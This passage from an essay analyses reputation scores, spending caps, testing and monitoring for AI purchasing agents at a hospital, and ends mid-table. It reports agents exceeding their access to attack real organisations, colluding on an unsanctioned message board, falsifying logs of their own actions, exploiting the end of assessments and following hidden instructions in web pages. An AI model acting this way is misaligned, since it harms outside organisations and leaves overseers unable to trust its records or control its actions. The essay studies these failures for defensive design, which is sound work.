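The lead agent obtained the harmful helper's answer in 25.9 percent of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6 percent when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that answer determined what happened rose less, from 18.1 to 25.3 percent. When another helper contradicted the harmful answer, the lead agent still acted on the harmful answer in 72.0 percent of cases, averaged across the systems.

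This is only indirect evidence about reputation scores, because the labels showed a model's name, tier or family rather than its record. A score based on conduct should be more informative than a brand. In the paper's worked examples, the mix of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results make it risky to assume that an agent will treat a displayed score as one piece of evidence among many.

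Mao and colleagues also tried three remedies with one lead model in three software environments. One remedy, hiding the labels, improved 20 of 24 measurements, although harmful final outcomes became slightly more common in two environments. Another, proving that the labels were genuine, made harmful outcomes more common in all three environments; in one, the harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1. For the hospital, signing a reputation score could therefore make the problem worse, because other agents have more reason to defer to a label that has been proven genuine.

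The hospital can avoid most of this by not showing the score to the agents. The gateway needs the score to decide whether an order can go ahead, and reviewers need it to plan their work. The scheduling agent needs only the stock records and the delivery date. AgentCap and the design by Larsen and Moghaddam both enforce permissions in ordinary code outside the model, so neither depends on showing agents a trust label.

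Trusting an agent is risky even when its score is hidden. Nipu and colleagues describe earlier experiments on the "trust-vulnerability paradox". When experimenters raised trust between agents, the agents completed more tasks, but they also disclosed more than they should and exercised more authority than their tasks required. Similarly, the agent with the highest score at the hospital has the widest permissions and the fewest reviews, so an attacker who takes control of it can do the most damage.

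For this reason, the hospital should set some limits that no score can raise. It could cap the total value of an agent's daily orders, require a pharmacist's signature for anaesthetics whatever the agent's record, and issue permissions that expire after one use. With a daily cap of £2,000, a hijacked agent could cost the hospital at most £2,000 in orders before staff look at the day's total.

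## The case against relying on a track record

Suppose the supplier's agent has placed 4,000 orders without a problem, and this morning it reads a product page with a hidden instruction to order forty times the usual number of catheters. The agent built its record while reading other pages, so the hospital can learn almost nothing from that record about this order. Opponents of relying on track records start from cases like this because a language model's next action depends heavily on the text it has just read. They want the agent's authority to depend on what the hospital can check now, or on limits that hold however the agent behaves.

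Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, describe a trust-authorisation mismatch, in which an agent keeps its permissions even after hostile text or its own error has corrupted the beliefs it acts on. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, objects that an agent can earn high ratings on easy tasks and then fail on hard ones. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, object that a score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose, and they cite measurements of public registries where inflating a score typically costs less than six cents. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, wants facts that anyone can recompute instead of claims that others have to believe.

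Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. Such a program could also decide whether any computation eventually stops, which is impossible. The proof rules out a perfect verdict on all agents, but not a useful estimate for one of them, and it applies to tests before access as much as to scores. The hospital also doesn't need to predict a forbidden order if its gateway will refuse it.

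### Checking each action against its risk

Refusing actions at the gateway is the most direct alternative to a score. Shi and colleagues propose comparing how far the system can trust the reasoning behind an action with how much damage the action could do:

safety margin = (T_B × T_I) / R

T_B, trust in the agent's beliefs, is the product of the reliability of the agent's sources, the model's certainty and the consistency of its answers when it works through the same question several times. T_I, trust in the plan, depends on the tool the agent wants to use and how safe the tool's output is. R is the largest of three risks: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to undo and how far the damage could spread. All of these lie between 0 and 1. The agent acts alone above a high threshold, the system blocks the action below a low one, and a person decides in between.

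Here is how the hospital might apply this, with thresholds of 1.2 and 0.8 and invented values:

| Order | T_B | T_I | R | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves, quantity taken from the hospital's stock system | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | The agent orders alone |
| Anaesthetics, quantity taken from the same system | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | A person decides |
| Gloves, quantity taken from an unverified web page | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | The gateway blocks the order |

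The two glove orders could be identical and come from the same agent on the same day. A reputation score would treat them alike.

Shi and colleagues work through two cases of their own. In the first, from December 2025, a phone assistant reportedly got its users' accounts frozen. Users had asked it to grab tickets in flash sales, and it tapped the screen so fast that the ticket services took the users for bots. The assistant had permission to tap and had no harmful goal. Shi and colleagues give its plan a low trust value, which produces a margin of 0.2 against a threshold of 1.2. In the second case, an advertisement contains a hidden instruction for an agent to transfer money, and the margin is 0.027 against a threshold of 1.5.

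They chose these values themselves, so the cases illustrate the formula without testing it. The thresholds also affect the results more than the trust values do. Trust can't exceed 1 and the phone assistant's action had a risk of 0.9, so the margin could never exceed 1.11. With those numbers, the formula amounts to a fixed rule that the assistant may never make such purchases alone. AgentCap and ClawSentry, the gate and the monitoring system described earlier, provide better evidence for checking individual actions, because their checks made attacks succeed much less often in benchmark tests.

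The hospital would struggle to fill in the formula for the supplier's agent. It can't see which pages the agent read or how certain the underlying model was, so it would have to ask the supplier or use only the risk side of the formula. It could do much better with its own scheduling agent, although measuring consistency means running the model several times for each action.

Checking actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists the files in a folder, which is harmless, and then deletes them. The hospital's split orders would get past such a check in the same way.

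The method also still needs some track records. One store for agent tools lists more than 34,000 third-party endpoints, too many for a fixed list of approved sources, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the system has to weight sources by reputation. The hospital would then need a track record for the web page instead of the agent.

### Testing before access

Baxi proposes that an agent earn its authority through an examination made up of three tests from his earlier work. The first checks whether the agent still follows instructions when the tester compresses them. In the second, the tester questions the agent over five turns and ends with a fabricated claim, to see whether the agent accepts it. The third presents an ethical dilemma with invented pressure from an institution, and measures whether the agent really changes its position when it should.

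An agent's tier depends on its weakest result, and each tier has a budget ceiling. Suppose the thresholds for tiers 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on every test, and the ordering agent scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.55. It gets tier 1, because its high scores on two tests can't make up for the 0.55 on the third. This rule is stricter than the averages that let an agent's glove orders make up for the approvals it evaded.

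Certificates also expire gradually, because the system multiplies every score by e^(−λt), where t is the time since the test and λ is the decay rate. Baxi doesn't set λ. At 1 percent a day, the agent's 0.55 would fall below 0.5 after about ten days, and even a perfect score would fall below 0.9 after eleven. A slower rate would save money on tests but leave the hospital relying on older results. Random retests catch some of the changes in between, and any change to the model's weights or architecture voids the certificate. That rule is an advantage over a score that carries on under the same name after the model changes. But the hospital would need proof of which model the supplier is running, and a supplier that rents its model from another company may not have it.

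Baxi acknowledges that full audits are expensive, that someone still has to calibrate the thresholds, and that the design only covers tasks whose rules a machine can verify. He has not tried the design with real or simulated agents. His earlier experiments support testing robustness separately from ability. Across nine models, for example, obeying constraints correlated only weakly (0.19) with getting the content right. But the experiments don't show that an agent that passes the tests will behave well when it buys catheters. A test result, like a track record, describes past behaviour, though under harder and better controlled conditions than ordinary work.

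One of his proofs also fails. He claims that average safety, weighted by the money each agent has at stake, never falls as agents join. If the existing agents have £10,000 at stake and a robustness of 0.9, and a newcomer joins with £1,000 and a robustness of 0.5, the average falls to 0.86. The budget ceilings limit the damage the newcomer can do, but they would do that without the tests.

### Deposits and bounded credit

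If money can limit the damage, the hospital could start by requiring a deposit from the agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that an agent pay a deposit before it takes on a high-consequence task, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently.

A deposit has to be large when detection is unlikely. If skipping a price comparison saves the supplier £20 and the hospital inspects 10 percent of orders, as before, skipping loses money on average only if the supplier forfeits more than £200 for each violation the hospital finds. Covering the hospital's losses could take far more. If a bad order can cancel £50,000 worth of operations, the supplier would have to lock up £50,000 to cover them fully. A national distributor could do that, but a two-person firm selling surgical thread probably couldn't,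 even if its agent were more reliable.

AgentValve limits the loss through a network of credit. Each participant states how much it is willing to risk on others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these commitments can cover it. If the hospital trusts a national purchasing body with £5,000, and the purchasing body trusts the supplier with £2,000, the hospital can have up to £2,000 at risk with the supplier. If the supplier creates fifty shell companies that vouch for one another for millions, the limit for the whole group is still £2,000, because every payment to the group has to go through the purchasing body's link to the supplier.

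Each payment reserves credit along its route until the buyer gives feedback or the deadline passes. Negative feedback destroys the reserved credit, while neutral feedback or none releases it. Positive feedback releases it and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth as much as the payment. A new seller can buy its first credit with a non-refundable fee of the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues attacked a prototype of AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the exposure stayed at the cap. Policies that added up positive feedback authorised 10,000 times as much. The result follows from the design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the prototype works as intended. It cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to process a common payment.

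Refused trade is the larger drawback. In a network built from real Ethereum payments, 44 of 100 sampled requests exceeded what the available credit could carry by any route. Even with the loosest limits tested on the length and number of routes, only half the requests went through. A larger and denser artificial network admitted nearly all of them, so the problem may shrink as a market matures, but that would not help a new supplier in a market that is still small and sparse.

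The cap limits only the money at risk at one moment, and Zhang and colleagues warn that losses can repeat. If the supplier ships catheters that are close to expiry and nobody notices before the feedback deadline, the supplier gets its credit back and can do it again. The cap also grows with every satisfied buyer. A seller that pays a £500 fee and then honestly delivers £15,500 worth of goods has £16,000 of credit, all of which it could abuse at once. AgentValve therefore does use a track record, stored as credit. It also counts only payments, but a £60 order for the wrong infusion sets could injure a patient.

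### Evidence that anyone can recompute

If the hospital and the supplier disagree about whether an order broke a rule, both could run the same check on the same signed data. Kroehl, whose company MolTrust built the system he describes, records an agent's authority in a signed file that lists what the agent may do, within what limits and until when. His sample file lets a shopping agent place up to 20 orders an hour between 08:00 and 20:00, each worth no more than 250,000 units of a digital dollar. A program compares each proposed action with the file and signs a verdict of allow or deny, and anyone with the same inputs can repeat the comparison. Both sides sign a record of each completed deal, so neither can invent one alone.

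This would improve the hospital's labels a good deal. If the hospital recorded a violation, the supplier could recompute the verdict instead of arguing about it. But the check can only find breaches of rules written in the file. The current version matches patterns in web addresses and can't yet handle rules with several interacting conditions. Each half of a split order would still get a valid "allow". A signature also can't show that the wards needed the gloves, and someone who controls both sides of a deal can sign twice.

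Kroehl's main proposal, the Combined Evidence Protocol, is meant to let outsiders check that the operator of a marketplace or platform followed its own published admission rules. The protocol requires five conditions at once: a waiting period has passed without a valid veto, enough organisations take part, they form enough independent groups, no organisation has too much voting weight, and no group does either. These conditions measure how widely and evenly organisations have adopted the protocol. None of them covers individual decisions to admit or exclude an agent, so those would have to be checked using the signed verdicts. The protocol also still depends on a score, because it counts only organisations above a minimum trust score.

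The system has run since March 2026, but one organisation still runs its registry, which holds only dozens of agents. Kroehl says the system's defences against fake identities are untested under attack.

### Holding the principal liable

A hospital that can recover its losses from an agent's supplier has less need to predict what the agent will do. Liability also gives the supplier a reason to test its software, which it can inspect far more closely than the hospital can. Tomašev and colleagues would admit an agent to their proposed market only if its cryptographic identity is tied to a verified legal owner, and would apply the same rule to agents that other agents create.

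Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents contribute to one outcome. If the ordering agent asks for the right catheters, a warehouse agent substitutes another size and a courier's agent delivers them to the wrong theatre, each owner can blame the others. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law as a precedent, since it holds a firm responsible as a single entity without first dividing the blame among its employees. Under Baxi's simpler rule for delegation, the agent that hands on a task is liable for violations by the agent that takes it. The hospital could write this rule into its contract, so that it claims from the supplier and leaves the supplier to recover the money from the courier.

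Liability compensates the hospital only after the harm, and only if the hospital can prove what happened and the supplier can pay. A firm with £100,000 can't cover a £1 million loss, and it has little financial reason to prevent the part it could never pay. Insurance could cover some of the shortfall. Tomašev and colleagues suggest premiums that depend on the agent's assessed risk, and insurers that refuse agents without adequate controls. This would also help the small firm that can't afford a £50,000 deposit. But an insurer has to estimate risk, and an agent's past claims would be obvious evidence to use.

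### The reply from defenders of track records

Defenders of scores can accept most of this and still point to harms that none of these methods would catch. Suppose the ordering agent buys 5 percent more than the wards use. Every order is within its limits, every verdict is "allow", and buyers give positive feedback because the gloves arrive on time. The surplus appears months later as expired stock. Only someone who compares many past orders with actual use will find the over-ordering.

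Tests also cover only the failures that testers thought of. If the agent misreads a packaging code that appears in one of every 200 orders, a test of ethical reasoning will never reveal the fault, but a record of 1,000 carefully checked orders has a better than 99 percent chance of containing at least one example. Although ordinary work is a poor way to look for rare attacks, it can expose faults like this that nobody expected.

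Deposits favour whoever has capital, and neither deposits nor liability can undo an injury. Defenders of track records can also point out that the alternatives often use a record too, such as the reputation of a source, credit from satisfied buyers or a minimum trust score. Their opponents still rely on past conduct, but in places where it does less damage if it misleads.

I think that last point favours the opponents more than the defenders.

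 A misleading record does little harm when something else caps the loss, and a great deal when nothing does.

### Fixed limits with a score below them

A track record can be combined with other safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues (2025) propose using entry tests, minimal permissions, deposits, reputation and legal liability together because they consider no single measure enough. Their argument depends on the measures failing for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss 10 percent of bad orders will together miss 0.1 percent, but if the same hidden instruction gets past all three, they still miss 10 percent. Two language models that read the same product page therefore give less protection than one model and a spending cap.

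For the hospital, the simplest combination is to let the strictest limit win:

unsupervised daily spending = min(fixed cap, tested limit, score limit)

Suppose the fixed cap is £2,000 and the limit based on the agent's test results is £1,500. The limit based on its score is zero if the score's lower bound is below 0.80, £1,000 if it is between 0.80 and 0.90, and £5,000 if it is above 0.90. The lower bounds that follow come from the earlier example.

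| Evidence behind the score | Lower bound | Score limit | Agent may spend alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own orders | 0.76 | £0 | £0 |
| Own orders and discounted reports | 0.85 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| The same, with clinic C's report counted in full | 0.94 | £5,000 | £1,500 |

Believing clinic C completely would raise the score limit fivefold, but the agent's actual authority would rise only from £1,000 to £1,500. If the agent failed a retest, the tested limit would drop to zero and no track record could restore it. Kroehl's sample file similarly sets both a maximum order value and a minimum trust score of 60 for the other party. Anaesthetic orders would still need a pharmacist's signature, because even a cheap order can injure someone.

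The fixed cap also determines how much the score matters. With a cap of £100 a day, the hospital would gain little from keeping scores. If both the cap and the tested limit were £100,000, a wrong score could be ruinous.

How much to rely on the score depends on the three questions of fact raised at the start. Opponents doubt that an agent's past conduct predicts its future conduct, that a bad record hurts anyone enough to change how an agent behaves, and that a hospital can tell which reports from other domains to believe.

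## Whether an agent's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour

Suppose the ordering agent has placed 300 orders at the hospital, a reviewer has checked every one, and none broke a rule. If the agent's true violation rate is p and the orders are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is still 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the hospital can't confidently rule out a rate of 1 in 100. In general, n clean actions leave a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate:

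(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Whether 300 orders without a violation are enough depends on how much a violation costs. If a bad glove order wastes £50, a 1 percent violation rate costs the hospital an average of 50p per order, but the average rises to £500 if a bad order can cancel £50,000 worth of operations.

| Clean orders | Upper bound on the violation rate | Loss per order at that rate, if a violation costs £50,000 |
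|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | £3,600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | £500 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | £37 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | £10 |

If each review costs £10, the hospital would need about 15,000 clean orders before this bound justified dropping the reviews. At ten orders a day, that would take about four years, and few suppliers will keep the same model that long.

The upper bound is a cautious figure, not a forecast. If every violation rate is equally likely at the start, as the beta score assumes, an agent with 300 clean orders has a 50 percent chance of at least one violation in the next 300. A hospital that already knows most ordering agents are reliable would put the chance lower. But if reviewers catch only 80 percent of violations, the upper bound after 300 apparently clean orders rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent.

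The hospital can also weaken the bound by choosing when to assess the agent. Suppose it restarts the count after each violation and promotes the agent after 300 clean orders in a row. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 percent of its orders has only a 5 percent chance of qualifying for promotion on its first attempt, but it will qualify after about 1,900 orders on average.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure the tester has never seen. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it. Unseen kinds matter most because the hospital can write a rule against a failure it has seen. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this chance divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 400 orders contained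 six missing budget codes, one wrong pack size and one split order, two kinds appeared once, so the chance of a new kind in the next order is about 2/400, or 0.5 percent.

On records of real coding agents, Li and colleagues' bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound that is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. They point out that no fixed number of tests is enough for every system, because one with very many rare kinds of failure could keep failing in new ways. Their basic guarantee assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the tasks the system will later face. They extend it to a different mix of tasks, but the tester has to know how that mix differs from the tests.

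Real harms can be so rare that a sample of ordinary size will probably miss them. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes a review by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Someone who read 300 of those runs at random would have had a better than 99 percent chance of seeing none of the incidents. But the rate of about 1 in 47,000 isn't a stable property of the models, because a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access they weren't supposed to have. The rate was presumably far higher in misconfigured runs than in properly sealed ones.

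### A new model under the same name

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and in July 2026 it relied on that judgement for new ones. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and gave the agents open internet access. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that it didn't revisit its earlier judgement quickly enough.

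The unsanctioned actions were very unevenly spread across the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A clean record from the other five models would have been a poor predictor of Mythos 5's behaviour on the same challenge. However, 9 out of 43 isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. One agent, active over a sustained period, took most of the actions, and later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also switched off some of the safety filters that protect ordinary users.

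Anthropic's three incidents show a similar difference between models from one company. As Help Net Security reports, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 also noted that its target was real, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research prototype stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. One incident per model is no evidence that newer models are safer, but the differences show that an organisation can assume little about an agent's behaviour when a supplier replaces one model with another.

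Changing an agent's instructions can also change its behaviour. Baxi, who proposed testing agents before giving them authority, had earlier measured how well nine models obeyed constraints as he compressed their instructions. Violations were most common at about 27 words and less common when the instructions were shorter or longer. A supplier that shortens its agent's instructions to save money could therefore change the agent's behaviour without changing the model. This wouldn't void Baxi's certificate, which is tied only to the model's weights and architecture.

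None of these works follows one deployed agent through an update. They show that behaviour can change sharply between models, but not how much of an ordering agent's behaviour usually stays the same after a routine upgrade.

### What the score should do at an update

Suppose the agent has completed 400 orders without breaking a rule when the supplier announces a new model. The hospital can keep the whole record, keep part of it, or start again. The table also shows how long a bad update would stay hidden under each choice if the new version broke a rule in 10 percent of its orders.

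| Treatment of the old record | Exact lower bound after the update | Orders before the bad version's score falls below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 0.99 | About 380 |
| Keep a tenth | 0.93 | About 20 |
| Reset | 0.05 | None |
| Reset, then 60 clean test orders | 0.95 | The bad version would almost certainly fail the tests |

If a domain kept an agent's full record after a change, the agent could commit about 38 violations before its score fell below 0.95. A full reset avoids that, but even a small repair would then erase the agent's record, and suppliers might delay useful repairs to protect their agents' scores.

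Keeping a tenth is a compromise, but the fraction is arbitrary. The hospital could instead estimate the chance that the update has changed the agent completely. Suppose it puts this at 10 percent. The old record implies a violation in about 0.25 percent of orders, and the beta score gives a newcomer 50 percent, so the forecast for the next order is

0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.2%

A small chance that the agent has changed completely outweighs most of the evidence from the 400 orders. This effect fades quickly, because a thoroughly broken agent would soon fail. After ten clean orders from the new version, the forecast falls to about 0.3 percent.

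Those ten orders are much less likely to reveal a small change. A version that breaks a rule in 1 percent of its orders has a 90 percent chance of completing all ten without a violation. A short retest is therefore enough to restore the agent's authority to order gloves, but not to place orders where a single mistake could cost £50,000. For those, the hospital should go back to reviewing every order until the new version has a record of its own.

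Violations need different treatment from good conduct. If the old version of a supplier's agent misread packaging codes and the supplier says it has fixed the fault, the hospital should test the new version for that fault and drop the old mark if it passes. If the supplier had told its agent to split orders, the mark should stay, because the supplier is still the same company.

### Hostile text and harder orders

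An agent can also behave differently without anyone changing it. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, tested this with simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test AgentCap. Singh collected 48 histories in which the agent passed an assessment, then continued each one twice with the same four tasks, once undisturbed and once with hostile instructions in the material the agent read. The agents committed no violations in 191 undisturbed tasks and 96 violations in 192 tasks with hostile instructions.

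Each pair of continuations started from an identical record, so the record couldn't have predicted which continuation would go wrong. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Newer models may resist better, but GPT-5.4 without added defences was still vulnerable in the AgentCap tests.

Even a long record may contain no hostile text. If one product page in 10,000 contains an attack and the agent reads one page per order, it has a 67 percent chance of completing 4,000 orders without encountering an attack.

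Difficulty can also change behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the limits of its task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. In the hospital, the equivalent might be a national shortage of infusion sets. An agent that has always found stock has never had to choose between reporting failure and ordering an unapproved substitute. The hospital could cheaply test which it would do by placing a mock order for something nobody can supply.

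A model's behaviour can also depend on the subject of the work. Baxi reports an experiment that tested seven models on ethical dilemmas in five fields. A model passed if it changed its position or lost confidence when it should have. Three of the seven (43 percent) passed in medical ethics, compared with six or seven (86 to 100 percent) in the other fields. With so few models, the size of the gap is uncertain.

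The agent's overall violation rate can rise when its mix of orders changes, even if its conduct on each kind of order stays the same. Suppose it breaks a rule in 0.1 percent of small orders and 5 percent of large ones. If large orders grow from 1 percent of its work to 20 percent, its overall rate rises from 0.15 to 1.1 percent. The hospital can predict this rise if it keeps separate records for each kind of order, but only for kinds the agent has already handled often enough.

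### Agents that can tell when someone is checking

If an agent behaves better when tested, its good results predict only how it will behave in other tests. An agent can also behave worse when it believes it is in a test, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked a real system that it had concluded was simulated. AISI still can't be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real.

Singh tested whether a language model can tell when an assessment has ended. He told the model to cause violations after the checks stopped, but its only guide was a hint before each task, which was right 80 percent of the time. On average, the model estimated a 7 percent chance that the checks were over while they were still running, and 74 percent afterwards. With random hints, the estimates were 14 and 49 percent. Better hints also raised violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per eight unchecked tasks, although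 the increase could be zero if all the missing outcomes ran against it.

This experiment measures what a model can do when someone asks it to exploit the end of an assessment. It is not evidence that an ordinary ordering agent would try to. Singh also cites 2026 work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that models' awareness of being tested had a limited effect on their behaviour.

A score built from ordinary orders has an advantage over an examination because the agent has no separate test to recognise. The hospital keeps that advantage only if it randomly selects which orders to review.

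### Building a reputation in order to spend it

A supplier might have its agent behave perfectly until the hospital stops checking, and then start padding orders. Of 100 suppliers, say 90 are honest and careful, 8 are careless and break a rule in 2 percent of orders, and 2 plan to cheat in this way. After 300 checked orders each, almost none of the careless suppliers will have a clean record, but both cheats will. The cheats then make up 2.2 percent of suppliers with clean records, slightly more than their 2 percent share of all suppliers, so a clean record makes carelessness unlikely but does not lower the risk of deliberate fraud.

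Singh compares this with cars that met emissions limits only during official tests, and calculates how much harm it allows. If the checks stop for good once the agent passes, the expected number of later violations is

v × E[(n − S₀)₊]

Here v is the violation rate after the switch, n is the total number of orders, and S₀ is the order at which an honest agent would pass. The plus sign means the difference counts as zero if the agent never passes in time. If the hospital stops checking after 300 of 1,000 orders and the agent then breaks a rule in 20 percent of the remaining 700, the hospital should expect 0.2 × 700 = 140 violations.

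Testing for longer reduces the expected number of violations in unchecked orders only if the agent's total work is fixed. If the agent always gets another 1,000 unchecked orders after passing, the hospital should expect 200 violations in them however strict the test was. Stricter tests also require more trials. In one of Singh's robot simulations, 45 percent of undisturbed episodes already failed his safety measure. Ruling out an increase of one percentage point there would take about 22,900 trials, and he had allotted 40.

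The result holds only if the attacker can tell when the checks end, the hospital can't withdraw its approval, and the attacker keeps its access. The hospital can remove the second condition by continuing to check orders and reserving the right to revoke its approval. If it reviews a random 10 percent of orders and the agent starts breaking rules in 20 percent, it will take an average of 50 orders to catch a violation, by which time the agent will have committed about ten.

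Singh tested continuous monitoring against an attacker that knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. The monitor permanently shut the agent down once it had strong enough evidence of excess violations. Average violations per 24-task run fell from 12.00 to 3.81, but the agents also completed fewer tasks, because they attempted an average of 12.21 instead of 24. The violation rate per attempted task fell from 50 to 31 percent. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 undisturbed runs. These simulations used an outside attacker, so they show that continued checks can limit the damage, but they don't measure how often a supplier would try this.

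A supplier can also exploit a good reputation by cheating a little at a time. Suppose 2 percent of an honest supplier's orders go wrong through ordinary mistakes, compared with 5 percent for a supplier that pads its orders. A hospital that is 99 percent sure the supplier is honest will still be 97.5 percent sure after one bad order, so a little padding is tempting. But if the padding continues, the hospital will become 99 percent sure of it after about 560 checked orders on average.

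Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a reputation of this kind can't last forever. In the hospital's terms, their theorem needs these conditions:

- Buyers don't know whether the supplier is committed to honesty or simply does what pays.
- Buyers see only imperfect evidence of the supplier's conduct, such as orders that sometimes go wrong by accident, and they all see the same evidence.
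- Over time, the evidence is good enough to distinguish honest conduct from dishonest conduct.
- Each buyer cares only about its current dealings.
- Constant honesty wouldn't be in the supplier's interest if buyers knew it was merely doing what pays.

The noise in the evidence is essential. If buyers saw every act of padding, a single one would destroy the supplier's reputation, so the supplier could have good reason never to pad. With noisy evidence, it can hide some padding among honest mistakes. It then either pads often enough for buyers to work out what kind of supplier it is, or stays honest forever, which the last condition rules out.

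The hospital doesn't meet all of these conditions, because it keeps its score private and expects to deal with the supplier for years. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) extends the result to private reputations and long-lived buyers. Both results concern the very long run, and a reputation can be accurate and useful for years before it fades. They also apply more to the supplier, which has interests, than to its software. If the supplier doesn't plan to cheat, updates and hostile text are greater risks to the hospital than strategic behaviour.

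### Copies that fail together

The 3/n bound assumes the orders are independent, but copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose ten copies of the ordering agent each place one order a day for 40 days, all without a violation. If the 400 orders were independent, the upper bound would be 0.75 percent. If violations by different copies on the same day have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the 400 orders by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. That leaves the equivalent of 73 independent orders and a bound of about 4 percent.

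The largest known case of AI agents misbehaving together happened in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It estimates that about 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a single research model.

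If 1,200 independent agents each had a 58 percent chance of joining, about 700 would be expected to join, so the total doesn't prove that the copies failed together. The timing is better evidence. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. But the agents also recruited one another and handed out assignments, so METR's findings don't separate the effects of a shared model and persuasion. The 1,200 also weren't a random sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

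Using several models helps against a shared flaw, and preventing agents from messaging one another helps against recruitment. In either case, the hospital shouldn't treat ten copies as ten independent agents when it sets limits. If each has a daily spending cap of £2,000, one hostile product page could cost the hospital £20,000 in a day, so it also needs a combined cap.

Copies of a model can also be poor reviewers of one another. METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the enormous transcripts, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled the investigators.

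METR also found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though every case it found was a small test. A hospital should therefore build its scores from the purchasing system's records, which the ordering agent can't edit, rather than from the agent's own log. When those records show a serious violation by one copy, the hospital should tighten its checks on every copy of that version the same day.

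## Whether a bad record costs an AI agent anything

A reputation score can filter out bad agents even if they have nothing to lose, as long as the record predicts what an agent will do. Hospitals can use failure records for infusion pumps in the same way, to stop buying a model that keeps breaking down. For a score to deter bad conduct, someone has to lose something because of a bad record, expect that loss in advance and be able to change what the agent does.

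A hospital that can only filter out bad agents has to catch each one at least once. If the supplier can bring an agent back under another name, the hospital has to catch it again each time.

### Returning under a new name

Researchers call this whitewashing, and the hospital's scoring rule does little to discourage it. Suppose an agent needs an exact lower bound of 0.80 to order without supervision. The ordering agent has 38 compliant orders, one missing budget code and one evaded approval. The table shows how many more compliant orders it would need.

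| Name the agent uses | Clean orders needed |
|---|---|
| Its current name, after one evaded approval | 12 |
| Its current name, after a second evaded approval | 38 |
| A new name with no record | 13 |

The supplier has no reason to change its name after one evasion, but after two, a new name would save it 25 orders. If new names are free, the supplier can use whichever name the hospital treats better, so the hospital can't use the score to treat the agent worse than it treats a stranger.

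When anyone can enter a market freely under a new name, participants who have been thrown out can return as strangers. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). As Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) explain in *Dissociative Identity*, they found that no equilibrium under these conditions does better than one in which newcomers have to pay dues. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own conduct.

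A small game shows why. Suppose a supplier earns £10 on an honest £50 order, but can keep the whole £50 by delivering nothing. The hospital always notices and never deals with that name again. New names are free, but each starts on probation. During probation the hospital reviews every order, which prevents cheating, and charges the supplier £10 per review, which cancels its profit. The table gives the supplier's long-run average profit per order.

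| Orders on probation | Always honest | Cheats after each probation, then returns under a new name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10 | £50.00 |
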